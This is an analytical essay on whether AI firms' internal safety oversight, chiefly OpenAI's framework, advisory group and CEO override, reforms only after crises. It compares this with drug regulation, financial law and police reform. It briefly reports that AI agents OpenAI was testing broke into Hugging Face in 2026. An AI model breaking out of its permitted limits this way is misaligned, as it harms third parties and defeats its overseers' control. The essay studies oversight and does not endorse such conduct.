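# Whether internal safety and oversight functions at AI firms reform only after crises

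## What does it mean to say that AI firms' safety oversight reforms only after crises?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models at a given time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each has internal oversight functions, which are the teams, committees, rules and procedures meant to find risks and, if necessary, delay or stop work. Because each firm designs, staffs and pays for its own oversight, people ask what makes it strengthen that oversight.

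The claim that AI firms reform their safety oversight only after a crisis, such as a scandal or an accident, can mean at least four different things, and evidence that settles one may have no bearing on the others. The claim is common, and events in 2026 seemed to support it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed a series of safeguards added since the break-in.

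### What the oversight functions can do

OpenAI has put in writing who decides what, so its arrangements serve as the main example here. Other developers may divide the powers differently.

Safety research teams test models for dangerous abilities, study how models go wrong and build safeguards. They usually learn of a problem first, but management hires them, funds them and can disband them. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether management has disbanded a team. For example, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

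A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the developer commits in advance to take specified measures if a model crosses a given threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well.

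Such rules let a firm make hard choices before it is under pressure from a launch date, but the firm can rewrite them. At OpenAI, a proposed change goes to an internal group for a recommendation and then to the chief executive. OpenAI also kept the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It can do so only if it says so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and its safeguards stay stricter than the rival's. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets some limits by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

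The internal group is the Safety Advisory Group, and later reforms often affect its powers. Staff run automated tests on a new model and send the group a report on its capabilities. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper research. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reads a second report, on safeguards, and recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or a person they name, makes the final decision and may do so without the group; the text states that the group cannot "filibuster". The same leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the group.

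The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The full board's power is the only one in the document that outranks the chief executive's, and it depends on someone telling the board in time.

Internal audit exists to deal with that dependence. In the "three lines" model, which many industries use, the people doing the work manage its risks, a separate risk or compliance staff checks them, and internal auditors check both. The auditors are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, as Schuett (2024) describes, so an executive cannot filter their findings. They cannot stop a launch themselves. There is little research on how this would work at an AI firm. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) found only one earlier study that mentioned internal audit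 in such labs, and Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, still found that internal assurance had received comparatively little attention.

OpenAI also lets any employee report a suspected breach of its framework, and the company investigates these reports itself. Employees can ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. Channels like these pass on information but give employees no decision-making power.

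Outside assessors test models or safeguards for an AI firm. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides when a release warrants outside assessment. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI announced embedded assessors in November 2026, who are members of outside organisations with continuing access inside the company. The article reports that OpenAI still controls which employees the assessors may freely talk to, and that one researcher complained that none of them could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

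These functions matter less if they start work too late. Developers use their newest models internally before anyone else can, and Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that governance of this internal use "appears absent". That was slightly overstated even in April 2025, because OpenAI's framework from the same month covered internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. But the gap remained in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute was still asking OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before broad internal use began instead of afterwards.

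Under the 2025 text, every function below OpenAI's board can inform the chief executive but not bind them. A reform can add testers, reports and committees without changing that.

### Incidents, scandals, crises and reforms

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits, whether or not the public noticed. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A scandal is public exposure of misconduct or neglect that brings blame on identifiable people or organisations. It can occur without an incident, for example if a company is exposed for breaking a promise about safety testing.

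The public sees only some incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet new legal requirements, lists ways it may learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. The law obliges developers to report the most serious incidents. Zhang and colleagues give the deadlines as 24 hours in California where there is imminent risk of death or serious injury, 72 hours for safety incidents under New York's RAISE Act, and, in the European Union's voluntary code, two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Firms can keep incidents below the legal threshold private, so the public record can omit both incidents that changed nothing and incidents that led to seemingly spontaneous reforms.

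A crisis is an incident or scandal serious enough that leaders believe they must respond quickly and visibly. Because this definition depends on what leaders believe, it is easy to argue in a circle by treating a reform as proof that leaders saw a crisis, then concluding that the reform followed one. Avoiding this requires evidence of alarm other than the reform itself, such as emergency meetings, halted work or hurried public statements.

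González (2019), in *The Social Origins of Institutional Weakness and Change*, met the same difficulty in studying Latin American police forces. Scholars of policing often cite crisis to explain reform, but she found the concept poorly defined, hard to identify in practice and "likely to overpredict reform". Anyone who looks back from a reform will usually find some crisis before it, but many crises lead to no reform.

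González defines reform strictly, and a close version of her definition works for AI firms. Under this version, a reform is a written change meant to permanently alter an organisation's structure, rules or practices. A temporary pause does not qualify. In August 2026, OpenAI kept many training and testing workloads on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. The stricter security requirement behind the hold would count as a reform only if the company wrote it down and meant to keep it. Dismissing an executive does not qualify either. González treats the firing of a high-ranking official as a symbolic response, a visible reaction that leaves powers, resources and decisions largely as they were.

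### Four claims that people run together

The strongest version of the claim is that safety oversight never reforms without a prior crisis. One clear reform with no crisis before it would refute this. In practice, people will disagree about how recent the crisis must be and whose crises count. If a crisis can be from any time, or if any accident in the industry counts, then some crisis precedes every reform and the claim can't be tested. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, and gave new laws as the reason. This looks like a counterexample, but it is hard to judge because much of the document describes procedures the company already had, and a defender of the claim could ask what crisis led to the laws.

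Writers easily slip into claiming that reform requires a crisis. The Global Americans review of González's later book presents a crisis, event or scandal as one of two necessary conditions for police reform. In her more careful 2019 article, González treats a scandal as a useful sign that public discontent has become broad, and allows that opinion may also shift gradually.

A different claim is that a crisis is sufficient to produce reform. A single crisis that led to no change, or only a symbolic response, would refute it, and González describes a good candidate. In March 1997, Brazilian television showed military police in greater São Paulo committing extortion, torture and an execution. Nearly two-thirds of people surveyed wanted the state's security secretary and police commander to resign, but González records only marginal reform. Few people would defend so strict a claim, however.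 A more interesting one is that a crisis makes reform more likely, which could be tested by comparing how often firms reform after crises with how often they reform at other times.

The claim can also be about frequency, meaning that most reforms follow crises, whether or not the crises caused them. A full list of reforms would refute this if fewer than half came within some stated period after a crisis. But a full list is hard to get. Reporters write about rule changes that follow a scandal and tend to ignore those a compliance team makes at other times, so a list built from news coverage is biased towards the claim.

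The final version of the claim is that only reforms prompted by a crisis endure. A lasting reform that no crisis prompted would refute it. Crisis reforms that later collapsed count against the belief that usually accompanies this claim, that a crisis makes reform endure, but they do not refute the claim itself. González has reported that police reforms in Latin America are highly vulnerable to political reversal. At AI firms, the changes of late 2026 are too recent to test either belief.

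Some of the claims can be true while others are false. Crises might be necessary for reform even if most of them change nothing. Most reforms might also follow crises simply because crises are common.

### Why timing alone proves little

Many reforms can follow incidents by coincidence when incidents are common. Suppose, for illustration, that each month has a 30% chance of an incident, independent of other months, and that a firm makes its reforms on random dates. The chance that three months pass without an incident is 0.7³, or about 34%, so about 66% of the reforms would fall within three months after one. A writer could truthfully report that two-thirds of the firm's reforms came soon after an incident, even though the incidents caused none of them.

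The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the window is six months, the share rises to about 88%. If incidents are rarer, with a 10% chance each month, the three-month share falls to about 27%. The number of cases matters too. Under the original assumptions, a firm with five independently timed reforms would see four or more of them follow an incident by chance about 44% of the time. Chance would produce 19 out of 20 only about once in 400 tries, so coincidence would be a poor explanation for that record, but the history of AI firms is closer to the five-reform case.

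Real reforms do not fall on random dates, which adds complications. More capable models can both produce more incidents and prompt firms to revise their rules, so incidents and revisions can rise together without one causing the other. Better monitoring, itself a reform, reveals incidents that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Some revisions also follow a schedule. OpenAI, for example, committed to reviewing its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, even if no incident had occurred.

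The rewrite of that framework shows why timing alone is not enough to identify a crisis reform. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the rewrite in August, a month after the break-in, but also connected it to Astra, a model that had come close to the Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI had already written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, so some rewrite was due. The break-in may well have changed the rewrite's speed or content, but finding out requires evidence such as earlier drafts, stated reasons, and new rules that match the particular failure.

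### Questions to put to each case

Five questions make cases comparable, whether the organisation is an AI firm, a police force or a bank.

- What triggered the change? The organisation's own account counts as evidence, but it has a motive to look responsive after a scandal and far-sighted without one. Plans that predate the event are worth more.
- What changed on paper? This means comparing the old text with the new one, including whatever the new one leaves out.
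- What changed in powers and resources? The test is whether somebody can now delay a launch, see a document or spend money who could not before. González (2023), in *Reforming to Avoid Reform*, describes police forces that steer politicians away from reforms threatening their autonomy and towards reforms that preserve it. A firm could do the same by hiring more testers and leaving the chief executive's override alone. Costs are informative here: Constantin put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which is harder to fake than a paragraph of policy.
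- Who decided? A rule that a chief executive adopted alone, the same chief executive can usually drop. A board, a regulator or a legislature makes reversal slower and more public.
- Did it last? A fair answer needs a date on which to check, and preferably a moment when keeping the rule was expensive, such as a rival's launch. A rule that has never cost the firm anything has not yet faced that test.

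## How does a crisis lead to reform, and when does it fail to?

Political scientists usually describe crisis reform as a sequence. An event draws attention to a problem, people argue over who is to blame, and opponents of change temporarily lose the power to block it. Someone puts forward an existing proposal, decision-makers adopt it, and attention moves elsewhere. The sequence can stop at any step. Most of the research behind it concerns legislatures, so it needs some adjusting to describe a company.

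### From event to rule

A focusing event is a sudden, visible, harmful event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later made it precise enough to study. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives Birkland's definition: the event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals that harm could follow, the harm falls on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will hold attention.

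Timing matters for AI firms because they can learn of an incident long before anyone else does. An incident that stays inside the company may alarm its executives, but it puts no outside pressure on them. If it becomes public later, they have had time to prepare an explanation.

Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that most natural disasters and industrial accidents change which issues dominate debate in their field. Interest groups then try to widen the issue or contain it. Much of this fight is about blame. DeLeo and colleagues explain that officials who can claim nobody could have foreseen an event shift responsibility from human failure to chance. An event that looks like bad luck may still bring in relief money, but it gives people less reason to take powers away from anyone.

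Kingdon's theory explains why attention and blame are not enough to produce reform. He described three streams that run largely independently of each other. In the problem stream, people argue over which conditions deserve action. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, sometimes for years before anyone has a use for them. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the strongest proposals as well thought out, technically viable and easy to implement. The politics stream contains elections, lobbying and shifts in the public mood. When the three streams come together, a "policy window" opens, and advocates have to get their proposal adopted before it closes. A crisis can supply the problem and disrupt the politics, but it doesn't produce a proposal.

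Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), argued that opponents of change win for so long because of policy monopolies. These are small groups of officials, experts and firms who control decisions in a field and rely on a favourable public image of their work. While that image stays favourable, policy changes in small steps. Once it doesn't, courts, other agencies and other committees claim a say, each success encourages more critics, and policy can change a great deal in a short time. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

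A disaster can ruin an industry's good image, but so can other things. According to a study of American nuclear power, the industry's good image and its hold on regulation were already failing in the early 1970s, years before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. A history that began with the accident would have credited it with a change that was already under way.

One explanation for why the window for reform closes is the "issue-attention cycle" that Anthony Downs described in 1972, in which alarm gives way to boredom as people realise what a solution would cost. According to DeLeo and colleagues, the window stays open for roughly as long as the press and public follow the event and the recovery from it.

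Fewer people can veto a reform inside a company than in a legislature. At OpenAI, a new rule needs only an alarmed chief executive rather than a majority vote. Reform can therefore come sooner, but the company can also repeal the rule without a legislature's approval once the chief executive's attention moves on.

### The US drug law of 1962

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments are a good case of what a crisis contributes to reform, because a version of the bill existed before the crisis began. The law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) demand proof that a new drug works. Since 1938, the agency had been able to demand proof only of safety.

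Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on drug prices in 1959. FDA historian John Swann tells the story in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. The hearings moved beyond prices when a former drug company executive complained about misleading advertisements and added that some of the products didn't work anyway. Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961. The industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some members of his own party opposed it, and the White House did not support it.

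Meanwhile thalidomide, a sedative sold in more than 40 countries, was causing severe birth defects. Swann puts the eventual total at 8,000 to 10,000 cases. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had repeatedly refused to approve the drug in the United States because the company's safety evidence was poor. By late 1961 two doctors, in Germany and Australia, had independently identified it as the cause, and it came off the German market. In the spring of 1962 the American cardiologist Helen Taussig, who had seen the affected children in Europe, told the FDA and then Congress about them. The *New York Times* and the Associated Press ran a couple of reports, and then the press lost interest.

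For more than half a year, the disaster was known to have thousands of victims, yet no policy window opened in Washington. A leak opened one in July, when Kefauver and his staff gave the *Washington Post* the story of Kelsey's refusal and the paper put it on the front page. Kefauver wanted to revive a bill that he later said was losing momentum, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. President Kennedy warned the country about the drug in August, both houses passed the bill unanimously, and Kennedy signed it in October.

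This was largely a near miss for the United States. The FDA identified 17 American cases, about ten of them from what the manufacturer called a clinical investigation, in which it had sent tablets to more than a thousand doctors. A small number of American victims, a much larger disaster abroad and a sympathetic heroine were enough to bring about reform.

The thalidomide crisis supplied the votes for the new drug law; Time's *New Drug Law* (1962) credited its passage to the public shock, not to Kefauver's three-year investigation. But the investigation had prepared much of the law's content. The efficacy requirement and the FDA's new control over prescription drug advertising both answered complaints from his hearings. Kefauver had started with drug prices, but the birth defects, a powerful argument for drug safety, gave no reason to make drugs cheaper. *Orphans in the Market* describes the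 bill that passed as significantly revised, with most of the provisions meant to increase price competition gone.

Parts of the law closely fitted the harm thalidomide had caused. Most of the American victims had received the drug through trials, and the law required patients' informed consent before they took part in one and gave the FDA more control over them. A new drug also now needed the FDA's approval, whereas previously it could go on sale if the agency failed to act within 60 days. The requirement that drugs be shown to work fitted badly, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. Henninger, in *Drug Lag*, a critical account of the law's effects, observes that the existing safety rules had allowed the FDA to catch thalidomide.

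A provision can fit the crisis badly and still be a good idea. Greene and Podolsky (2012), in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals*, treat the efficacy requirement as the groundwork for modern drug trials. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, which argues against animal testing, instead calls the amendments an example of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, so the animal tests that the law encouraged could have missed the drug that prompted it. This is a fair objection to relying on those two species, but others, such as rabbits, are susceptible.

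The 1938 law had a similar history, but it matched the crisis that prompted it more closely. Bills to strengthen drug regulation had been stuck in Congress even under a sympathetic Roosevelt administration. Then in 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous chemical relative of antifreeze, and people began to die within days. The sale was legal because nobody had to test a drug before selling it. The new law closed that gap by requiring proof of safety before sale.

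### Crises that change little

School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to conflict over what the problem is. Each side fills the debate with its own account of the cause, partly to crowd out the other's. They also cite research finding that isolated events tend not to create opportunities for reform, which arise instead as experience of a problem accumulates.

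Some crises produce a lot of legislation but little reform. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of disease outbreaks in the Congressional Record and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020, and COVID-19 dominated both more than any earlier outbreak had. Congress passed eleven related laws between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. The laws paid for treatment, testing and economic support, but none tried to change institutions to prevent another pandemic. Although that assessment was made while the emergency was still going on, the distinction between relief and reform is also useful for AI firms. Spending on cleanup after an incident is weak evidence that a firm has changed the rules that allowed it.

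The same problem led Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, to ask what would make an AI crisis productive. Their paper, written for the British policy institute Chatham House, is about binding agreements between states, which they think are nearly impossible for now because the United States and China are competing. They chose three past crises to differ from one another, including in how institutions responded.

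When the financial crisis of 2007–08 began, central banks and finance ministries already had the powers and expertise to act. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and adopted stricter capital rules for banks. Under one of the new measures, regulators score the largest banks and automatically impose heavier supervision and capital surcharges on those above certain thresholds, similar to how an AI firm's safety framework works.

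In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain centralised its handling of cyber crises afterwards, but very little changed internationally. According to Chatham House, this was because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism.

COVID-19 did far more damage than WannaCry but produced few lasting international mechanisms. Governments disputed the origin of the virus, blamed each other and competed for vaccines, while the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

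Chatham House draws four conditions for reform after a crisis from these cases. People have to frame the incident as a shared threat rather than an isolated failure. Somebody needs authority that others accept as legitimate. Institutions and procedures for acting must already exist. And the main actors' incentives must align well enough to keep the reform going after the emergency.

All four conditions are plausible, but three cases can't establish them. The financial crisis met nearly every condition and COVID-19 met hardly any, so comparing them doesn't show which condition mattered. All three cases are crises, which leaves out any reform that happened without one. The paper's closing lessons also attribute the financial response to a somewhat different set of four factors: symmetric harm, existing capacity, clarity about causes and concentrated authority. A single AI firm can easily meet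 the conditions about authority and procedure, since its chief executive can order a change at once. It is less clear that a firm would meet the condition about incentives, because a safeguard that slows it down benefits any rival that goes without it.

The Chatham House paper mainly advises governments to write measures before a crisis. It recommends that they draft treaties with a fixed core and interchangeable parts, agree on "red lines" that would activate them, and give AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test AI models, a formal role in a crisis. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. American negotiators had a full draft ready years before countries agreed on the amendment. The example supports drafting early, but no sudden disaster brought about the agreement, which came when political positions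 had shifted and the draft was already available.

### The dispute over laws made in haste

Ready-made proposals also draw the strongest objections from critics of crisis legislation. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made the best-known case in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). Congress had passed the act almost unanimously in July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. Among other things, it required independent audit committees, stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited, banned most company loans to executives and made executives certify their companies' accounts. Romano reviewed the available research and found little reason to expect these measures to work. She argued that reformers had been promoting most of them long before Enron,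 and that Congress adopted them with hardly any debate about the evidence.

She later generalised the argument in *Regulating in the Dark* (2014). She argued that legislators act just after a crisis, when they know least about what went wrong, so they adopt ready-made solutions. The American legislative process then makes the mistakes hard to correct. She proposed making crisis laws expire unless Congress reviewed and renewed them, and letting regulators grant exemptions in the meantime.

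John Coffee of Columbia Law School replied to an earlier version of this argument, and to others like it, in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He started from the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action. Millions of investors and taxpayers each lose a little from weak financial regulation, so few of them organise. Banks have a great deal at stake and lobby constantly, so in ordinary years they win. A crash makes the public angry and attentive enough for politicians to beat the banks, but only briefly. Enforcement then slackens as markets recover, a pattern Coffee called the "regulatory sine curve". On this view an expiry date is dangerous, because the law would come up for renewal when the banks had regained their advantage.

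Romano and Coffee agree that crises produce most major financial laws. Romano's argument holds only if Congress would write better laws in calmer times, but Coffee thinks it would then write weak ones or none.

The 1962 drug amendments partly support both Coffee and Romano. Kefauver's bill made no progress before the crisis, as Coffee would expect, and its central provision had already been proposed by then, as Romano would expect. But that provision still governs drug approval more than sixty years later, so the fact that an idea is old and poorly matched to a crisis is weak evidence that it is bad. The FDA's underfunding also supports Coffee's view. According to the history magazine Distillations, Congress has failed to give the agency enough money for its new duties each time it has passed a significant drug reform, including in 1962.

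Coffee's worry seems to me more serious than Romano's for AI firms' internal rules. Romano's depends on bad laws being hard to repeal, but a company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes. Her argument still applies to AI legislation.

### Change without shocks

James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), object that theories built around shocks miss much of how institutions change. They distinguish four processes:

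- Displacement: new rules replace old ones, sometimes slowly.
- Layering: people add new rules on top of the old ones, which stay in force.
- Drift: the rules stay the same while circumstances change, so their effect changes.
- Conversion: people put an existing rule to a new use.

Which process occurs depends partly on how easily defenders of the old rules can block changes, and partly on how much room the rules leave for interpretation. When the rules are loose, Mahoney and Thelen expect drift if the defenders can block changes and conversion if the defenders are too weak to do so.

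Even the drug law looks less sudden given the FDA's earlier practice. Swann mentions that before 1962 the agency had already decided, in selected cases, that a drug could not be safe unless it was effective. This was conversion, because officials were using a safety rule to judge efficacy. Congress later made the practice explicit and general, and the randomised controlled trial became the standard form of proof as people worked out what the law required. Thalidomide explains why Congress acted in October 1962, but much less about where the efficacy standard came from or how it developed afterwards.

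OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is an example of layering at an AI firm, since the company added it to its existing rules. Drift can happen even if a rule's wording stays the same. For example, a rule that requires safety tests before public release protects less as a company does more with its models before releasing them. OpenAI's arrangements also resemble the combination that Mahoney and Thelen associate with drift, because the chief executive can block changes to the framework and terms such as "adequate safeguards" leave room for judgement.

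Drift and conversion are hard to observe because they leave no new text that researchers could date. A count of written reforms therefore misses some of the ways oversight strengthens or weakens between crises, which makes crises look more important than they are.

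## When do police forces, intelligence services and civil services reform?

Police forces, intelligence services and civil services have a lot in common with frontier AI developers. They do work that political leaders depend on, know more about it than their supervisors do, and can make trouble for anyone who tries to change them. They are also much older than AI firms, so researchers can check whether a reform was still in force ten or twenty years later.

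Scandals have often led police forces, intelligence services and civil services to reform only when leaders also risked losing an election. Some reforms came without a scandal, and several that followed a scandal did not last.

### Why leaders leave the police alone

Latin American countries that moved from dictatorship to democracy usually reformed their armies soon afterwards. But González finds in *Authoritarian Police in Democracy* that they rarely reformed the police, even though the police had been central to the dictatorships' repression.

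Her explanation is structural power, the influence an organisation has because those who would regulate it depend on what it provides. The political scientist Charles Lindblom used a similar idea in 1977 to explain why governments treat business so carefully. Voters blame the government for a recession, so the government needs firms to keep investing. González applies this to the police. If officers patrol less, crime rises and voters blame the governor. During a festival in São Paulo in 2013, officers deliberately relaxed their patrols and violence rose sharply. Police can also do politicians favours. Journalists documented that the Buenos Aires provincial police spied on the governor's opponents in the mid-1990s.

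Politicians and police therefore tend to settle into what González calls accommodation, in which the police cooperate and the politicians let them run themselves. The police can win open arguments over policy, keep a proposal off the agenda, or persuade the public that reform causes crime.

Voters could outweigh all this if they agreed, but they usually don't. People in poor districts, who suffer most of the police violence, may want restraint while wealthier people want tougher policing. Sometimes the same people want both. In a 1997 survey in Buenos Aires, 92% of respondents distrusted the police and 45% supported giving them more authority to fight crime. When opinion is this divided, a politician gains little from reform and risks a fight with the police.

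A scandal can unite opinion for a while, because people who used to support the police or ignore the issue join the critics. Politicians know the anger will fade, so they can wait it out unless an opposition party is strong enough to use it against them. Under González's theory, reform is therefore likely only when opinion is united and the opposition is strong.

| Public preferences about the police | Weak opposition | Strong opposition |
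|---|---|---|
| Divided | Accommodation, no reform | Accommodation, no reform |
| United by a scandal | Symbolic response, such as dismissing a commander | Reform |

She judges an opposition's strength by its share of the vote, the offices it holds elsewhere, its resistance to the government's bills, the incumbent's approval rating and how soon the next election is. A strong opposition doesn't help reform when public opinion is divided, because it can just as easily attack the government for being soft on crime.

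### Buenos Aires, Colombia and São Paulo

In January 1997, police officers in Buenos Aires Province murdered the photojournalist José Luis Cabezas. Students, unions, business groups and human rights organisations held protests that continued every month. The governor, Eduardo Duhalde, had promised a "profound reform" of the police the year before. He responded to the murder by removing some allegedly corrupt officers and supporting the investigation, but in May he gave in to police pressure and replaced his reformist security secretary.

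Nine months after the murder, the province had still not reformed its police. In October, Duhalde's party lost the province's legislative elections, its first defeat there in a decade. Duhalde, who hoped to become president in 1999, declared an emergency in the police a month later and forced all its commanders to retire. Within months the province had created a civilian security ministry, abolished the post of police chief and divided up the force's command.

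Colombia already had a strong opposition but had no scandal that united people. Its National Police had been in crisis for a decade. Drug cartels had infiltrated the force, nearly 3,000 officers had died violently between 1982 and 1992, and police had murdered large numbers of poor and homeless people. President César Gaviria was remaking much of the state and pushed difficult reforms through Congress, but a police reform bill died in committee in 1992. His approval rating had fallen from 70% to 29% by then, but his opponents attacked him over issues other than policing.

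On 28 February 1993, someone raped and murdered a nine-year-old girl, Sandra Catalina Vásquez, inside a Bogotá police station. The next day, the government and legislators announced a shared agenda for the rest of the term that did not include police reform. By late March, President Gaviria had set up two commissions on police reform. In August, the same Congress that had let an earlier reform bill die passed an amended version almost unanimously.

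This case is good evidence that a crisis alone is not enough to bring reform. The Colombian police had been in crisis for years, and about 1,500 children had been murdered in the country the year before. González argues that this particular murder mattered because it turned scattered complaints into a shared demand.

São Paulo State has tried and failed twice to reform its police. Franco Montoro won the governorship in 1982 on a promise to restore the rule of law, and had a police reform plan ready. He removed a notoriously violent unit from patrol, and in response the police stood by during riots. Business groups opposed him, residents asked for the unit's return, and an opposition candidate campaigned against his security policy. Montoro dropped the plan.

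The second chance came in March 1997, when television showed police violence in Favela Naval, a poor community near the city. The share of people who thought the police too violent rose from 44% in a 1995 survey to 73%. Governor Mário Covas apologised, dismissed two senior officers and gave a permanent legal basis to an ombudsman's office that had no authority over the police. The ombudsman proposed a new disciplinary code, but the security secretary sent it to the police commander for comment and it went no further. Covas faced little political risk in stopping there. He had won his last election by more than ten points, and the largest opposition party in the legislature had received 24% of the vote.

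Three places are a small sample for testing a theory with two conditions, and São Paulo and Buenos Aires differed in more than the strength of their oppositions. Public opinion is also hard to measure separately from scandal, because González defines a scandal partly by the broad outrage it causes. The timing within each place is stronger evidence. In Buenos Aires, reform followed after the opposition grew stronger during a continuing scandal. In Colombia, it followed a scandal that broke when the opposition was already fairly strong.

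### How police forces replaced the reforms they disliked

The Buenos Aires reform did not last. According to González, the provincial police convinced citizens that it had increased crime, and a candidate who promised to be tough on crime narrowly won the governorship and refused to implement the reform. She told Harvard Kennedy School that in both Argentina and Colombia, election campaigns revived the fear of crime and the reforms were undone "piece by piece".

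Colombia's police were subtler and replaced the reforms they disliked with ones they could accept, which González calls policy substitution. She sorts reforms by how much they threaten a force's control over itself to explain what the police were trying to avoid.

| Type of reform | What it changes | Example | Threat to autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Adds an outside body with no authority over the police | Ombudsman's office, citizens' council | Low |
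| Operational | How officers do their everyday work | Community policing, body cameras | Low |
| Structural | Internal rules on matters such as discipline and promotion | New disciplinary code | Moderate |
| External oversight | Gives civilians outside the force authority over it | Colombia's police commissioner | High |

Colombia's 1993 law contained all four types. The police most resisted the new civilian commissioner, whose office lost influence, was underfunded and closed in 1997. The police had unusual leverage because the United States was paying for much of the war on drugs and favoured their commander, General Rosso José Serrano. President Ernesto Samper, weakened by a scandal over drug money, was in a poor position to fight him. In 1996 Samper told an audience of officers that the country should "let the police regulate itself".

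Meanwhile, the police ran their own reform programme. They removed 7,000 officers suspected of corruption, sent commanders on university management courses, surveyed citizens' satisfaction and introduced community policing. A former defence adviser said the police had learned that "if we don't reform ourselves, they'll reform us". Fear of the next crisis also drove these reforms, but the police chose them.

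The force did become more capable, and its approval rating stayed above 60% from 2000 to 2013. That also made it harder to control. Two later scandals led the government to set up commissions, which recommended outside oversight in 2004 and 2015, but the government did not act on either recommendation. During the protests of 2019 to 2021, police repression left dozens of people dead.

São Paulo's police acted before legislators could pass anything. After Favela Naval, their commander argued that structural change would make the police worse and promised changes in behaviour instead. The force adopted community policing, partly on a Japanese model, and wrote standard procedures. Homicides in the state fell by 73% between 2001 and 2008, though many scholars credit a criminal organisation that controlled violence in poor districts. The police still killed 940 people in 2017, a number equal to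 about a quarter of the state's homicides.

It can be hard to tell policy substitution from sincere improvement, because a commander who believes in better training and one who wants to avoid outside control may announce the same programme. It is more informative to look at what happened to the original proposal. In Colombia the new training came with the removal of the commissioner, and in São Paulo with the rejection of the disciplinary code.

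### How long a scandal keeps officers honest

American police departments provide a test of whether a scandal changes behaviour for long. Sherman (1978), in *Controlling Police Corruption*, compared four departments that appointed a reforming chief after a corruption scandal: Oakland, New York City, the small city of Newburgh in New York State, and a Midwestern city given the pseudonym "Central City".

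Nobody could count the bribes, so he measured how organised the reported corruption was. He looked, for instance, at how many continuing arrangements involved more than one officer and how high in rank the corruption went. Regular arrangements are easier to catch than one-off bribes, so he expected officers to abandon them first if they feared detection.

All four police departments Sherman studied improved after their scandals. But Central City had changed none of its controls after an earlier big scandal in the 1960s, and organised corruption there fell, then returned to its old level in about two years. In Oakland it stayed low for more than twenty years after the reforms of the 1950s, and in New York it was still low when Sherman's data ended four years after the scandal.

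Sherman's explanation is that Oakland and New York looked for ongoing corruption, whereas Central City investigated old allegations. New York went from one internal investigator for every 533 officers to one for every 64. It recruited honest officers as informants and set up tests, such as handing officers a "lost" wallet to see whether they returned it. The new leadership also removed some causes of corruption, including an arrest quota that encouraged vice officers to lie about evidence. Supervisors who failed to look for corruption among their subordinates could lose their positions.

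Central City told suspects about an investigation as soon as it began, and its investigators worked office hours. The rate at which it dismissed officers fell after the scandal, while the rates in New York and Oakland rose.

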